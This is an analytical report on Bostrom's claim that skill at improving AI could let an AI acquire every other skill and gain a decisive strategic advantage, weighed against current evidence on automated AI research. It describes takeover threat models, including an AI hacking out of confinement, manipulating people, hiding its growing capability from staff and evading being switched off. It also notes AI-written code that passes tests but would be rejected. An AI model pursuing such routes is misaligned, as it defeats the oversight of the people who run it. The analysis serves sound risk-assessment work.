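# Intelligence amplification as a route to every other capability and to power

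## Where the idea comes from

Intelligence amplification, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is an AI system's skill at improving its own thinking or that of its successors. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI with enough of this one skill could use it to acquire every other skill it lacked, and then use those skills to gain power over the world. This differs from the more familiar claim that AI will become very capable. Companies might build very capable systems through decades of work by thousands of people, even if Bostrom is wrong about what an AI could do with this one skill.

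### Good's argument

The central thought is nearly half a century older than the book. The mathematician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one much better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work. So an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people do, and what it designed could be better than itself. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War, called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (The paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963. Good finished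 it in May 1964, according to a note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, which is probably why some authors give the earlier year.)

Good's brief argument leaves out the quantities. Suppose the first machine can design a slightly better second one. Good's premises don't settle whether the third will be a bigger or smaller advance, or whether each will take a week or ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later attempt to treat the thesis formally, identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains from the intelligence it uses to improve itself.

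Good also starts with a machine that already outperforms every human at every intellectual task, including designing machines, so he assumes most of what is strange about the idea. Bostrom's version starts with a less capable machine.

### Six skills, and what makes one a superpower

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* begins with the success of our own species. It argues that humans have somewhat greater mental faculties than other animals, which let us transmit culture better and so dominate the planet. A much greater intelligence might therefore bring extreme power. In a review quoted in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 8* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, without bringing such power. Davis suggested that a supercomputer would perhaps be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a bigger brain but no dominion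 over us.

That is a fair objection to any general rule that more brain means more power. Bostrom's next step is less exposed to it, because there he replaces intelligence in general with six particular skills, each with a definite use to an AI that wants to take control of the world. In Grace's guide they come out roughly like this:

- Intelligence amplification: raising its own intelligence, one improvement at a time.
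- Strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support, steering what people do, and talking its way out of human control.
- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, or breaking out of confinement.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

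Bostrom says an AI has a "superpower" in one of these skills when it is sufficiently better at it than others are. A strategist has to be far better than rival planners, a manipulator far better than the people it wants to influence, and a hacker far better than computer security experts. The bar is higher for the other three skills. An AI has the intelligence amplification superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can have it at a time. The AI would have to outdo all the AI laboratories on earth put together, including any AI they were using.

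This places the superpower late in the process rather than at the start. A system far from having it could still speed up AI research a great deal, and so help develop its successors.

Five of the skills get an AI money, machines, allies or weapons. The first, intelligence amplification, makes the AI itself more capable, and can make it better at the other five. Bostrom illustrates this with a takeover scenario from Yudkowsky, in which an AI designs biological molecules, has commercial laboratories make them, and finds a person gullible enough to help turn them into a primitive nanotechnology. An AI without internet access would first have to talk or hack its way out. Bostrom writes that if it could do neither, it might begin by using intelligence amplification to become good at one of them.

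Bostrom allows that strategizing and social manipulation together could also yield the full set of skills. An AI that could persuade anyone of anything could persuade AI researchers to build the skills it lacked, but it would depend on the researchers being able to do so. With intelligence amplification, the AI could do that work itself.

The book uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world. An AI could destroy civilization, and itself along with it, without ever having such an advantage. A frightening new weapon doesn't guarantee one either. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had very few, and the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. It is unclear whether an attack would have ended in American domination.

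Bostrom's argument about intelligence amplification concerns only what a system could do. A system might hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it, and Bostrom leaves the question of what such a system would want to the book's next chapter.

In this report, "intelligence amplification" means increasing a machine's intelligence, but elsewhere the phrase often refers to the older idea of amplifying human intelligence. William Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, wrote of amplifying intelligence in 1956, and in the early 1960s J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart developed the idea of computers as tools that help people think. Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute built such a system and used it to help build the system itself. This also created a feedback loop, but people did the thinking.

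### How developers make a model

I. J. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. The developers of today's AI models have mostly managed without that understanding. They start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, and use a training procedure to find good values for those numbers.

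In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make the right words more likely. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* observes that models develop sophisticated capabilities from this training alone. This is plausible because predicting the next line of a proof or program well takes some grasp of proofs and programs.

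The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from a variant that uses tasks a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes how the model writes out an attempt, an automatic check marks the answer right or wrong, and further training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more common. Code suits this method well because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Salvaggio warns that gains on checkable tasks do not imply gains in everything else a self-improving system would need.

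When people run the trained model, its numbers stay fixed, and it responds to whatever it receives by producing text a word or part of a word at a time. If developers give it tools, such as the ability to run programs, and let it work through many steps, they call it an agent. Running one copy costs very little compared with training, so a company with a finished model can run a great many copies at once.

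All of this takes computation, or "compute", which is used for three purposes. Training compute is used to produce the final model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, usually on smaller models, before a full training run. Inference compute is used to run the finished models, for customers or for the company's own researchers. Much the same chips can serve all three purposes, so a company that runs more AI agents as researchers may have less hardware left for the experiments those agents propose. Using figures from around 2023, the UK government estimated that developing the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds, and expected this to rise to hundreds of millions or even billions.

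### What AI researchers do all day

An AI would have to take over the work of getting from one model to a better one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get the available compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs, improve efficiency and collect data. In practice the jobs overlap. A small study cited in the report sorts the work by activity instead: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying what others have done. The research also can't continue unless somebody does the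 non-research work of raising money, hiring staff and buying or renting hardware.

AI research automation means handing this work over to AI systems, and it is well under way. At the July 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which future models train. This was far more than the employee could have made alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 reports that AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

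Toner and colleagues report that some observers think this resembles the early stages of the loop that Good described. Others compare it to the shift from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers much more productive without causing an intelligence explosion.

### Recursive self-improvement

The usual name for Good's loop is recursive self-improvement, and authors use it for rather different things.

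Yudkowsky, who popularized the term, wrote in 2008 that recursion is what happens when someone gives an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms, a line quoted in the essay *Lossy self-improvement*. Yudkowsky called an AI designed for this a "seed AI". The LessWrong wiki entry *Recursive self-improvement* emphasizes the ability to improve. An agent that merely improves itself may make steady gains, whereas one that also gets better at making improvements gains more from each step than from the one before. The entry treats this as nearly automatic, but it isn't, because the remaining improvements might get harder to find faster than the agent gets better at finding them. The entry also predicted that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than seed AIs would. That may be true, but the systems now doing AI research are neural networks.

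More recent definitions of recursive self-improvement exclude human involvement. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, published on the news site Axios, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. The AI Security Institute likewise uses the term for the full automation of AI research. By that standard, it has not happened yet. Scribner reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, but humans still direct the experiments that the AI systems run.

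Here, recursive self-improvement means, more broadly, a process in which each improved AI system helps make the next improvement, with or without human help. In this sense it has already begun, but it is still unclear how strong it is and how it will change as people do a smaller share of the work.

Salvaggio rightly asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. A seed AI changes its own program. At an AI company, many copies of one model help the staff train another, which may start from scratch with a different design and different data. Intelligence amplification covers both cases because it includes skill at improving a successor as well as skill at improving oneself.

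## The argument that one skill would suffice

Bostrom makes his case over several chapters and never numbers its steps. Written out as a list, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI becomes superhuman at improving AI.
2. Its improvements compound, each one helping to produce the next.
3. The AI can direct the gains at any other skill.
4. Those skills yield power over the world.
5. All of this happens before anyone else catches up or stops it.

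Together, the five premises imply that an AI that starts with one outstanding skill can end up with a decisive strategic advantage, but the argument fails if any of them is false. If the first is false, no AI has the skill in question. An AI might have the skill but make improvements that don't compound. For example, it might halve the cost of training, find a few smaller savings, and then find very little more. Or the improvements might compound only within AI research, so that the AI becomes a better and better researcher but still can't negotiate a contract. An AI could also acquire all six skills on Bostrom's list and gain less from them than expected, because controlling armies and factories takes more than cleverness. Finally, other companies might have a similar system within months, or the staff might notice what was happening and switch the AI off.

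The overall argument of Bostrom's book does not depend on one skill being enough. An argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, uses self-improvement only to support the claim that someone may well create a superintelligence this century. It treats the claim that a superintelligence could take control of the earth's resources separately. On that reading, the danger remains even if people reach superintelligence another way. The five premises above support the narrower claim that skill at improving AI would be enough.

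### Multiplying the premises

Suppose someone thinks each of the five premises is 80% likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, the chance is about 59%.

But the premises are not independent, so with each at 80%, the chance that all five are true could be anything from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the premises were always either all true or all false, and zero if exactly one of them was always false. For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 75% chance that conditions favor the argument, making each premise 95% likely, and a 25% chance that they don't, making each only 35% likely. Each premise still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 58%.

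When the probabilities of several premises are multiplied, each should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Yudkowsky calls the failure to do this the "multiple stage fallacy". A skeptic splits a prediction into stages, gives each a modest probability as if the stages were independent, and multiplies them to get a tiny probability.

Some of the connections help the argument. If improvements compound quickly, rivals have less time to respond. Bostrom thinks a takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would almost certainly end before a second project began its own, whereas one lasting decades would probably involve several projects at once. The skills an AI acquires could also help it avoid interference. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, for example, the AI uses its strategic skill to hide how capable it has become.

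Other connections between the argument's steps weaken it. Bostrom expects a promising project to attract researchers and money around the world, including to its competitors. So an AI that becomes visibly superhuman at improving AI may make it harder for its own project to stay ahead. And if the skill is easy to build, several companies will probably build it.

It is also easy to count the same advantage twice. Bostrom's intelligence amplification superpower requires an AI to exceed the rest of the world combined. If the first premise means that, then the AI is already far ahead of its rivals in AI research, and much of the last premise follows. But the first premise is then far harder to satisfy than it looks, because an AI can be better than every human researcher while a competitor's AI is just as good.

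### Direct and indirect reach

The boldest-sounding premise is that the AI could use its gains in intelligence to develop any other skill. Bostrom supports it by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. A system's direct reach is what it can do with its current abilities, while its indirect reach includes what it could do after building something better suited to the job. A programmer who plays chess badly can't beat a grandmaster, but might write a program that can.

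Bostrom introduces the distinction to compare three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks much like a person but far faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Their direct reaches differ, since a crowd of ordinary minds does well on work that divides into parts but may make no progress on work that can't be divided. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could match *In Search of Lost Time*. But any of the three forms could in time create the other two, so their indirect reaches are the same.

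A company running many copies of one model has something closer to the collective form. If none of the copies can solve a problem, adding more may not help, but the copies might design a better model that can.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to skills. An early self-improving AI might be good at mathematics and programming but very bad with people. It could build whatever skills it lacked, including empathy and political judgment, if it were skilled enough at intelligence amplification. The argument therefore doesn't depend on skill at AI research overlapping with skill at persuasion, only on the AI being able to make something persuasive.

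Chess is a favorable example for this argument because a chess program can play itself millions of times and the rules settle who won, while neither is true of politics. Even if an AI could eventually build any skill, indirect reach sets no limit on how long that may take. Bostrom applies the term so broadly that he puts present-day humanity in the same class as a superintelligence, supposing that we can eventually create one.

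Bostrom goes further with what he calls the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The threshold is the level of capability at which a singleton that was patient, careful about existential risks and free of opponents could go on to colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks that humanity passed this level long ago but lacks the unity and wisdom of such a singleton. One could even argue, he thinks, that we passed it soon after our species evolved, when people had stone axes and fire.

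If people with stone axes had the universe within their indirect reach, then having something within indirect reach can't be worth much by itself. Bostrom more or less accepts this. He says that, above some minimum, a system's absolute level of capability hardly matters if it has no competitors, because it has time to develop whatever it lacks. If it has competitors, its capability relative to theirs matters. So the distinction between direct and indirect reach makes it fairly easy to believe that an AI could eventually acquire any skill, but most of the difficulty remains in the premises about compounding and rivals.

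### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a more exact form. Chalmers uses "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

The second step works by induction. Suppose the first AI+, AI₁, is 10% more intelligent than its creators. Chalmers then needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Given that thesis, AI₁ can design a system, AI₂, that is 10% more intelligent than the best its creators could design. AI₂ can design AI₃ in the same way, and so on. At 10% per generation, AI₄₉ would be the first system more than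 a hundred times as intelligent as AI₁'s creators.

Chalmers offers a contrasting case in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation is still more intelligent than the last, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Good's observation that a better designer can design a better designer is true in both cases.

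Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious obstacle to self-amplification, though he finds the proportionality thesis fairly plausible. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small in the scheme of things, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is a good example of a small advantage producing an enormous result once, but it doesn't show whether the next small advantage will produce as much. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that both Chalmers and Bostrom rely on assumptions about growth that they haven't adequately supported.

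The thesis could also fail if more intelligent systems are not better designers, and one might doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word. He supposes that people can create a system with more of some capacity G than they have, and that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. G might be programming ability. He also supposes that we care about some other capacity H, such as scientific reasoning or the ability to take over the world. If G explodes and H is suitably correlated with it, H explodes too.

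The correlation between G and H can be loose, since Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in G will produce any given increase in H. In one of his illustrations, a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H grew as fast as G. A sufficiently loose correlation could add far more generations, but the argument would still hold because it sets no limit on how long the process may take.

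G only has to go along with the capacity to create systems that have H, a capacity Chalmers writes as H′, even if H doesn't rise in the system that is good at G. In his example, better designers may be better at designing happy systems even if they aren't happier themselves. This is very close to Bostrom's indirect reach. Both require less of the AI's present abilities but add a step of construction.

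Chalmers's conclusion is also weaker than Bostrom's. He concludes that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. It doesn't follow that one system will dominate. Chalmers also stipulates that one stage coming "soon after" another means within decades. That is reasonable for his purposes, but a gap of decades would be a problem for Bostrom's argument, because it would give everyone else time to build their own systems.

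Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People might decide not to create such systems, or the systems might see no advantage in creating successors. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating a greater AI+ could overcome this obstacle if it came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it. So which system comes first can matter even in Chalmers's version of the argument, where nobody is trying to take over the world.

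### Could other skills do the same?

An AI could also start from a skill other than intelligence amplification. Bostrom allows that one with superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion could get human researchers to improve it. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, a reader extended the point to nearly every skill on the list. An AI with ordinary social skills could probably recruit researchers too if it had a lot of money, which it could get by hacking or doing valuable work. Skill at technology research would also bring in money, provided the AI had a basic ability to operate in the economy.

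This is a good objection to treating amplification as a unique master skill. Bostrom also says that building a machine with any one of the six superpowers appears to be "AI-complete", which roughly means as hard as building human-level intelligence in general. If so, an AI that has one of them may already have much of what it needs for the rest. Bostrom considers a possible exception, an engineering AI that is brilliant at inventing technology but incompetent at everything else. He doubts it because such an AI might have to interpret vague requests, cope with unexpected faults and work out how to obtain materials.

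The same doubt applies to an AI that does AI research. Running a research program may take judgment, planning and communication as well as programming. That makes it easier to believe the AI could acquire other skills, but only because it would start with several.

Amplification still has the advantage that the AI does the research itself. On the other routes it depends on human researchers, and adding more of them may not help much. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide in the series, used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, which would slow down AI researchers too. But an AI can at least add researchers quickly, by running as many copies of itself as its hardware allows.

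The other routes are also harder to hide. Another participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion imagined an AI that made trillions by trading shares, which its owners could use to fund more powerful AI. Someone replied that the world would permanently shut the stock markets rather than let one trader dominate them. An AI improving itself inside its developer's data center would attract less attention, at least from outsiders.

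Intelligence amplification and money can both compound. A rich investor has more to invest, but a larger fortune doesn't by itself improve the investor's skill. A successful improvement to an AI researcher does make it better at AI research.

Amplification replaces the researchers, but the AI still needs chips and electricity. An AI that is superb at designing AI but has no money must work with the hardware its owners provide, so it may need some of Bostrom's other skills before it can make full use of amplification.

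Another participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion gave a practical reason for an AI to put amplification first. If it redesigns its own architecture, it may have to relearn everything it knows, so it would be wasteful to master diplomacy before the design had settled. This reasoning fits today's models, which are often trained from scratch, better than it fits Bostrom's picture of a program that edits itself. But the same participant noted that learning all the other skills afterwards could give a competing project time to take off.

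### From skill to power

Ernest Davis objects to the next step in the argument, from an AI having all six skills to its having power. He says a supercomputer might stand to us as an elephant does to a mouse.

The example counts less against Bostrom than it may seem to, because he doesn't measure intelligence by brain size. He notes that sperm whales have brains about five times as large as ours, and that elephants probably exceed us in raw computational power. He defines a quality superintelligence as one at least as far above us in quality of intelligence as we are above elephants, so a machine with only an elephant's advantage over a mouse would not count.

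This answers Davis partly by definition. It leaves open whether a much better AI would have the kind of advantage that humans have or the kind that elephants have. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* replied that there could be both. On this view, today's supercomputers may already have the elephants' kind, and their existence might mean that AI with the humans' kind will arrive soon. That may be right, but it gives us no way to tell the two apart in advance.

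Davis also attributed to Bostrom the views that intelligence is potentially infinite and that it could bring "virtual omnipotence". *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that Bostrom claims neither. MIRI is right, and the argument needs only enough power to defeat any opposition. But Bostrom's illustrations still involve great power. In one, an AI covers the earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities, perhaps within days or weeks.

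The human case has another weakness. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion asked why general intelligence should get the credit if better transmission of culture made us dominant. The important change might have been a specific improvement in storing and communicating information. Another participant noted that human capabilities had grown greatly in the last 20,000 years without a matching change in human intelligence. A third replied that Paleolithic humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

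These points are reasonably consistent. Some mental difference got our species started, and accumulated knowledge accounts for most of our progress since. AI systems should be good at accumulating knowledge. Bostrom observes that a digital mind can be copied with its learning intact, while every human child has to learn from scratch. The human case therefore suggests that something much better than us at learning and sharing knowledge could become very powerful. It is weaker evidence about how a contest between AI and humans would go. Our ancestors took tens of thousands of years to become dominant, and no other animals were planning to stop them. An AI would face governments, armies, and people who had already read about the danger.

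His more direct argument is that an AI's power "resides in its brain, not its hands". The AI would need some way to act on the physical world, but one obedient human helper would probably be enough to get started. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI needs superhuman ability to design the molecules and develop the nanotechnology, but not to find a gullible person on the internet, since swindlers already do that every day.

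This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's lack of a body for safety. It gives weaker support for expecting a quick victory, because the scenario depends on self-replicating molecular machinery. If the AI can't make that machinery, it has to use ordinary factories, trucks and employees, which slows it to their pace and gives many more people a chance to notice what it is doing.

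## Why skill at AI research may become superhuman first

The first premise of Bostrom's argument is that an AI becomes superhuman at improving AI. For this skill to be the source of the others, it also has to come early. An AI that could already persuade, plan and invent better than anyone would hardly need intelligence amplification to acquire those skills, although it might use it to improve them further. The case for this skill coming early rests partly on the nature of AI research and partly on who would be building the AI and why.

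### Work that a computer can score

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and a program can score much of it without human help. This suits reinforcement learning, which needs very many scored attempts. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, time how fast it runs, and measure whether a small model trained for an hour predicts unseen text better than the previous one did. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research amounts to software engineering, which describes making a training run faster better than it describes deciding what to train.

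Recent progress mostly fits this explanation. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress. These mainly cover programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately trained for. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in areas where results are harder to check. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This fits the explanation slightly less well, because WeirdML V2 sets models unusual machine-learning problems and so is closer to AI research than most benchmarks. But it had only about a year of data from before the newer training methods, which is too little to support a firm conclusion.

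Suppose a developer wanted to train a model to persuade a government minister to change a policy. Each attempt might take months to produce a result, and the developer couldn't repeat it ten thousand times under the same conditions. The developer could use simulated ministers, but the model would then learn what persuades the simulations, which may not work on real ministers. Strategy has the same problem, but results take even longer and depend heavily on luck. In physical engineering, simulators help with some designs, but someone eventually has to build the engine and test it.

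The contrast with persuasion is the least convincing of these. Developers already train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating partly measures whether the answer persuaded the person. Chatbot companies also have an enormous number of conversations to learn from. So persuasion at the level of a good salesperson could easily come early, though this argument doesn't extend to talking a hostile government out of its plans.

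### What developers have and what they want

Developers also own excellent material for training an AI researcher, including the code for their models and the results of their experiments, even failed ones that are never published. They evidently want to protect these records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

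AI companies have records of their own research, but no comparable records of how foreign ministries negotiate or how manufacturers fix a faulty turbine. They would have to buy those records or persuade the owners to share them. Each company has only its own research records, so several competitors have this advantage.

AI companies also have a particular incentive to automate AI research. Automating legal work gives a company a product to sell, whereas automating AI research gives it a way to improve all its products, including the next automated researcher. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies could gain a decisive advantage by automating first, which gives them strong reasons to take people out of the process. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached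 its target of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The incentive to automate AI research first is limited because customers pay for other skills. Many businesses would like an AI that can sell things, and an AI company short of cash might build that first. But AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and they work for the companies that build AI.

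Those companies can also use a model before anyone outside can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than they have released and loosely estimates that they run them with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. An AI that does AI research can do useful work entirely inside the company, where the people watching it are among those best able to understand and correct its mistakes. An AI diplomat would have to deal with outsiders, and an AI that designed engines would need access to a workshop.

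### Reasons to expect a different order

Computers can score experiments much more easily than they can score the choice of experiment. "Research taste" is researchers' term for skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It may take months to discover that a choice was bad. Even then, the idea may have been good and the execution poor, and nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have produced. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work to which reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

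Running a research program is a lot like strategy in this respect. The argument that AI research is easy to score applies best to the parts that least resemble the other skills on Bostrom's list. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the related possibility of AI advancing rapidly at particular kinds of optimization without becoming good at every kind of algorithmic improvement. They also consider a case where AI's "lack of taste" leaves some of the research to people.

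A second difficulty is that the most informative experiments are slow and expensive. Small tests are cheap, but some ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones. Suppose a small test costs $100 and a full-scale training run costs $100 million. For the price of one full-scale run, an AI could practice on a million small tests. It would probably become extremely good at improving small models, but it would get very few chances to learn which improvements also work on large ones.

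Testing the AI researcher is expensive as well. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of comparing AI with people on 50 tasks of 32 hours each. With two people per task, this would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

Skill at mathematics or hacking may become superhuman first instead. Both fields share the features that make AI research a good candidate, and in some ways have them to a greater degree. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and a mathematician doesn't need to train a giant model to find out whether a theorem is true. It is clear whether a hacker's attack has worked, and developers can set up as many practice targets as they like. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude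 Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project, after which fixing the flaws took longer than finding them.

Bostrom's argument hardly changes if mathematics comes first, since proving theorems doesn't bring anyone much power. Hacking coming first would matter more, because hacking is one of the six skills. An AI that was already a superb hacker could steal hardware or a rival's model before it was any good at AI research, but a run of frightening hacks would also give everyone else a reason to tighten security. The argument only needs AI research to come before the skills that would otherwise be hard to get, above all strategy and the design of physical technology.

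### Engineering

It is hard to say how close AI is to superhuman skill at AI research, partly because the work involves so many different tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A simpler scheme divides the work into engineering, coming up with ideas, and judging which ideas and results to trust. The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far it has been.

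The best-known measure of engineering skill is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve for each model, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

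where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls off. At t = h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. The horizon measures the human working time that a task represents, and the model may finish much sooner.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. This performance is still far below Bostrom's standard for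 a superpower, which requires an AI to exceed the rest of the world combined.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which would change the 27-hour figure to about 12 or about 62 hours.

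In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. All the growth in time horizons since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so the small difference in difficulty below that point can't explain it.

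A more serious worry is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a different index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the conversion would have to be very bad to produce a gap that large if none existed.

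OpenAI's data also show that the "research intern" has uneven skills. It can do some jobs that would take a person days, but still fails at many that would take an afternoon. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

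AI-written code can also pass tests without being good. METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

Models do best when someone has fixed the goal and a computer can score each attempt quickly. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times, so Mythos Preview is superhuman at this task.

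METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people did similar work with AI help. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 or newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for further training an existing model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from changing models, though much smaller than the jump from 3 to 52.

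AI is also getting better at some of the less tidy engineering. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company says it would normally take two to three days. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged success, and the mix of tasks changed over time.

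### Coming up with ideas

AI agents working from their own ideas have already beaten human researchers by a wide margin on one research problem. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

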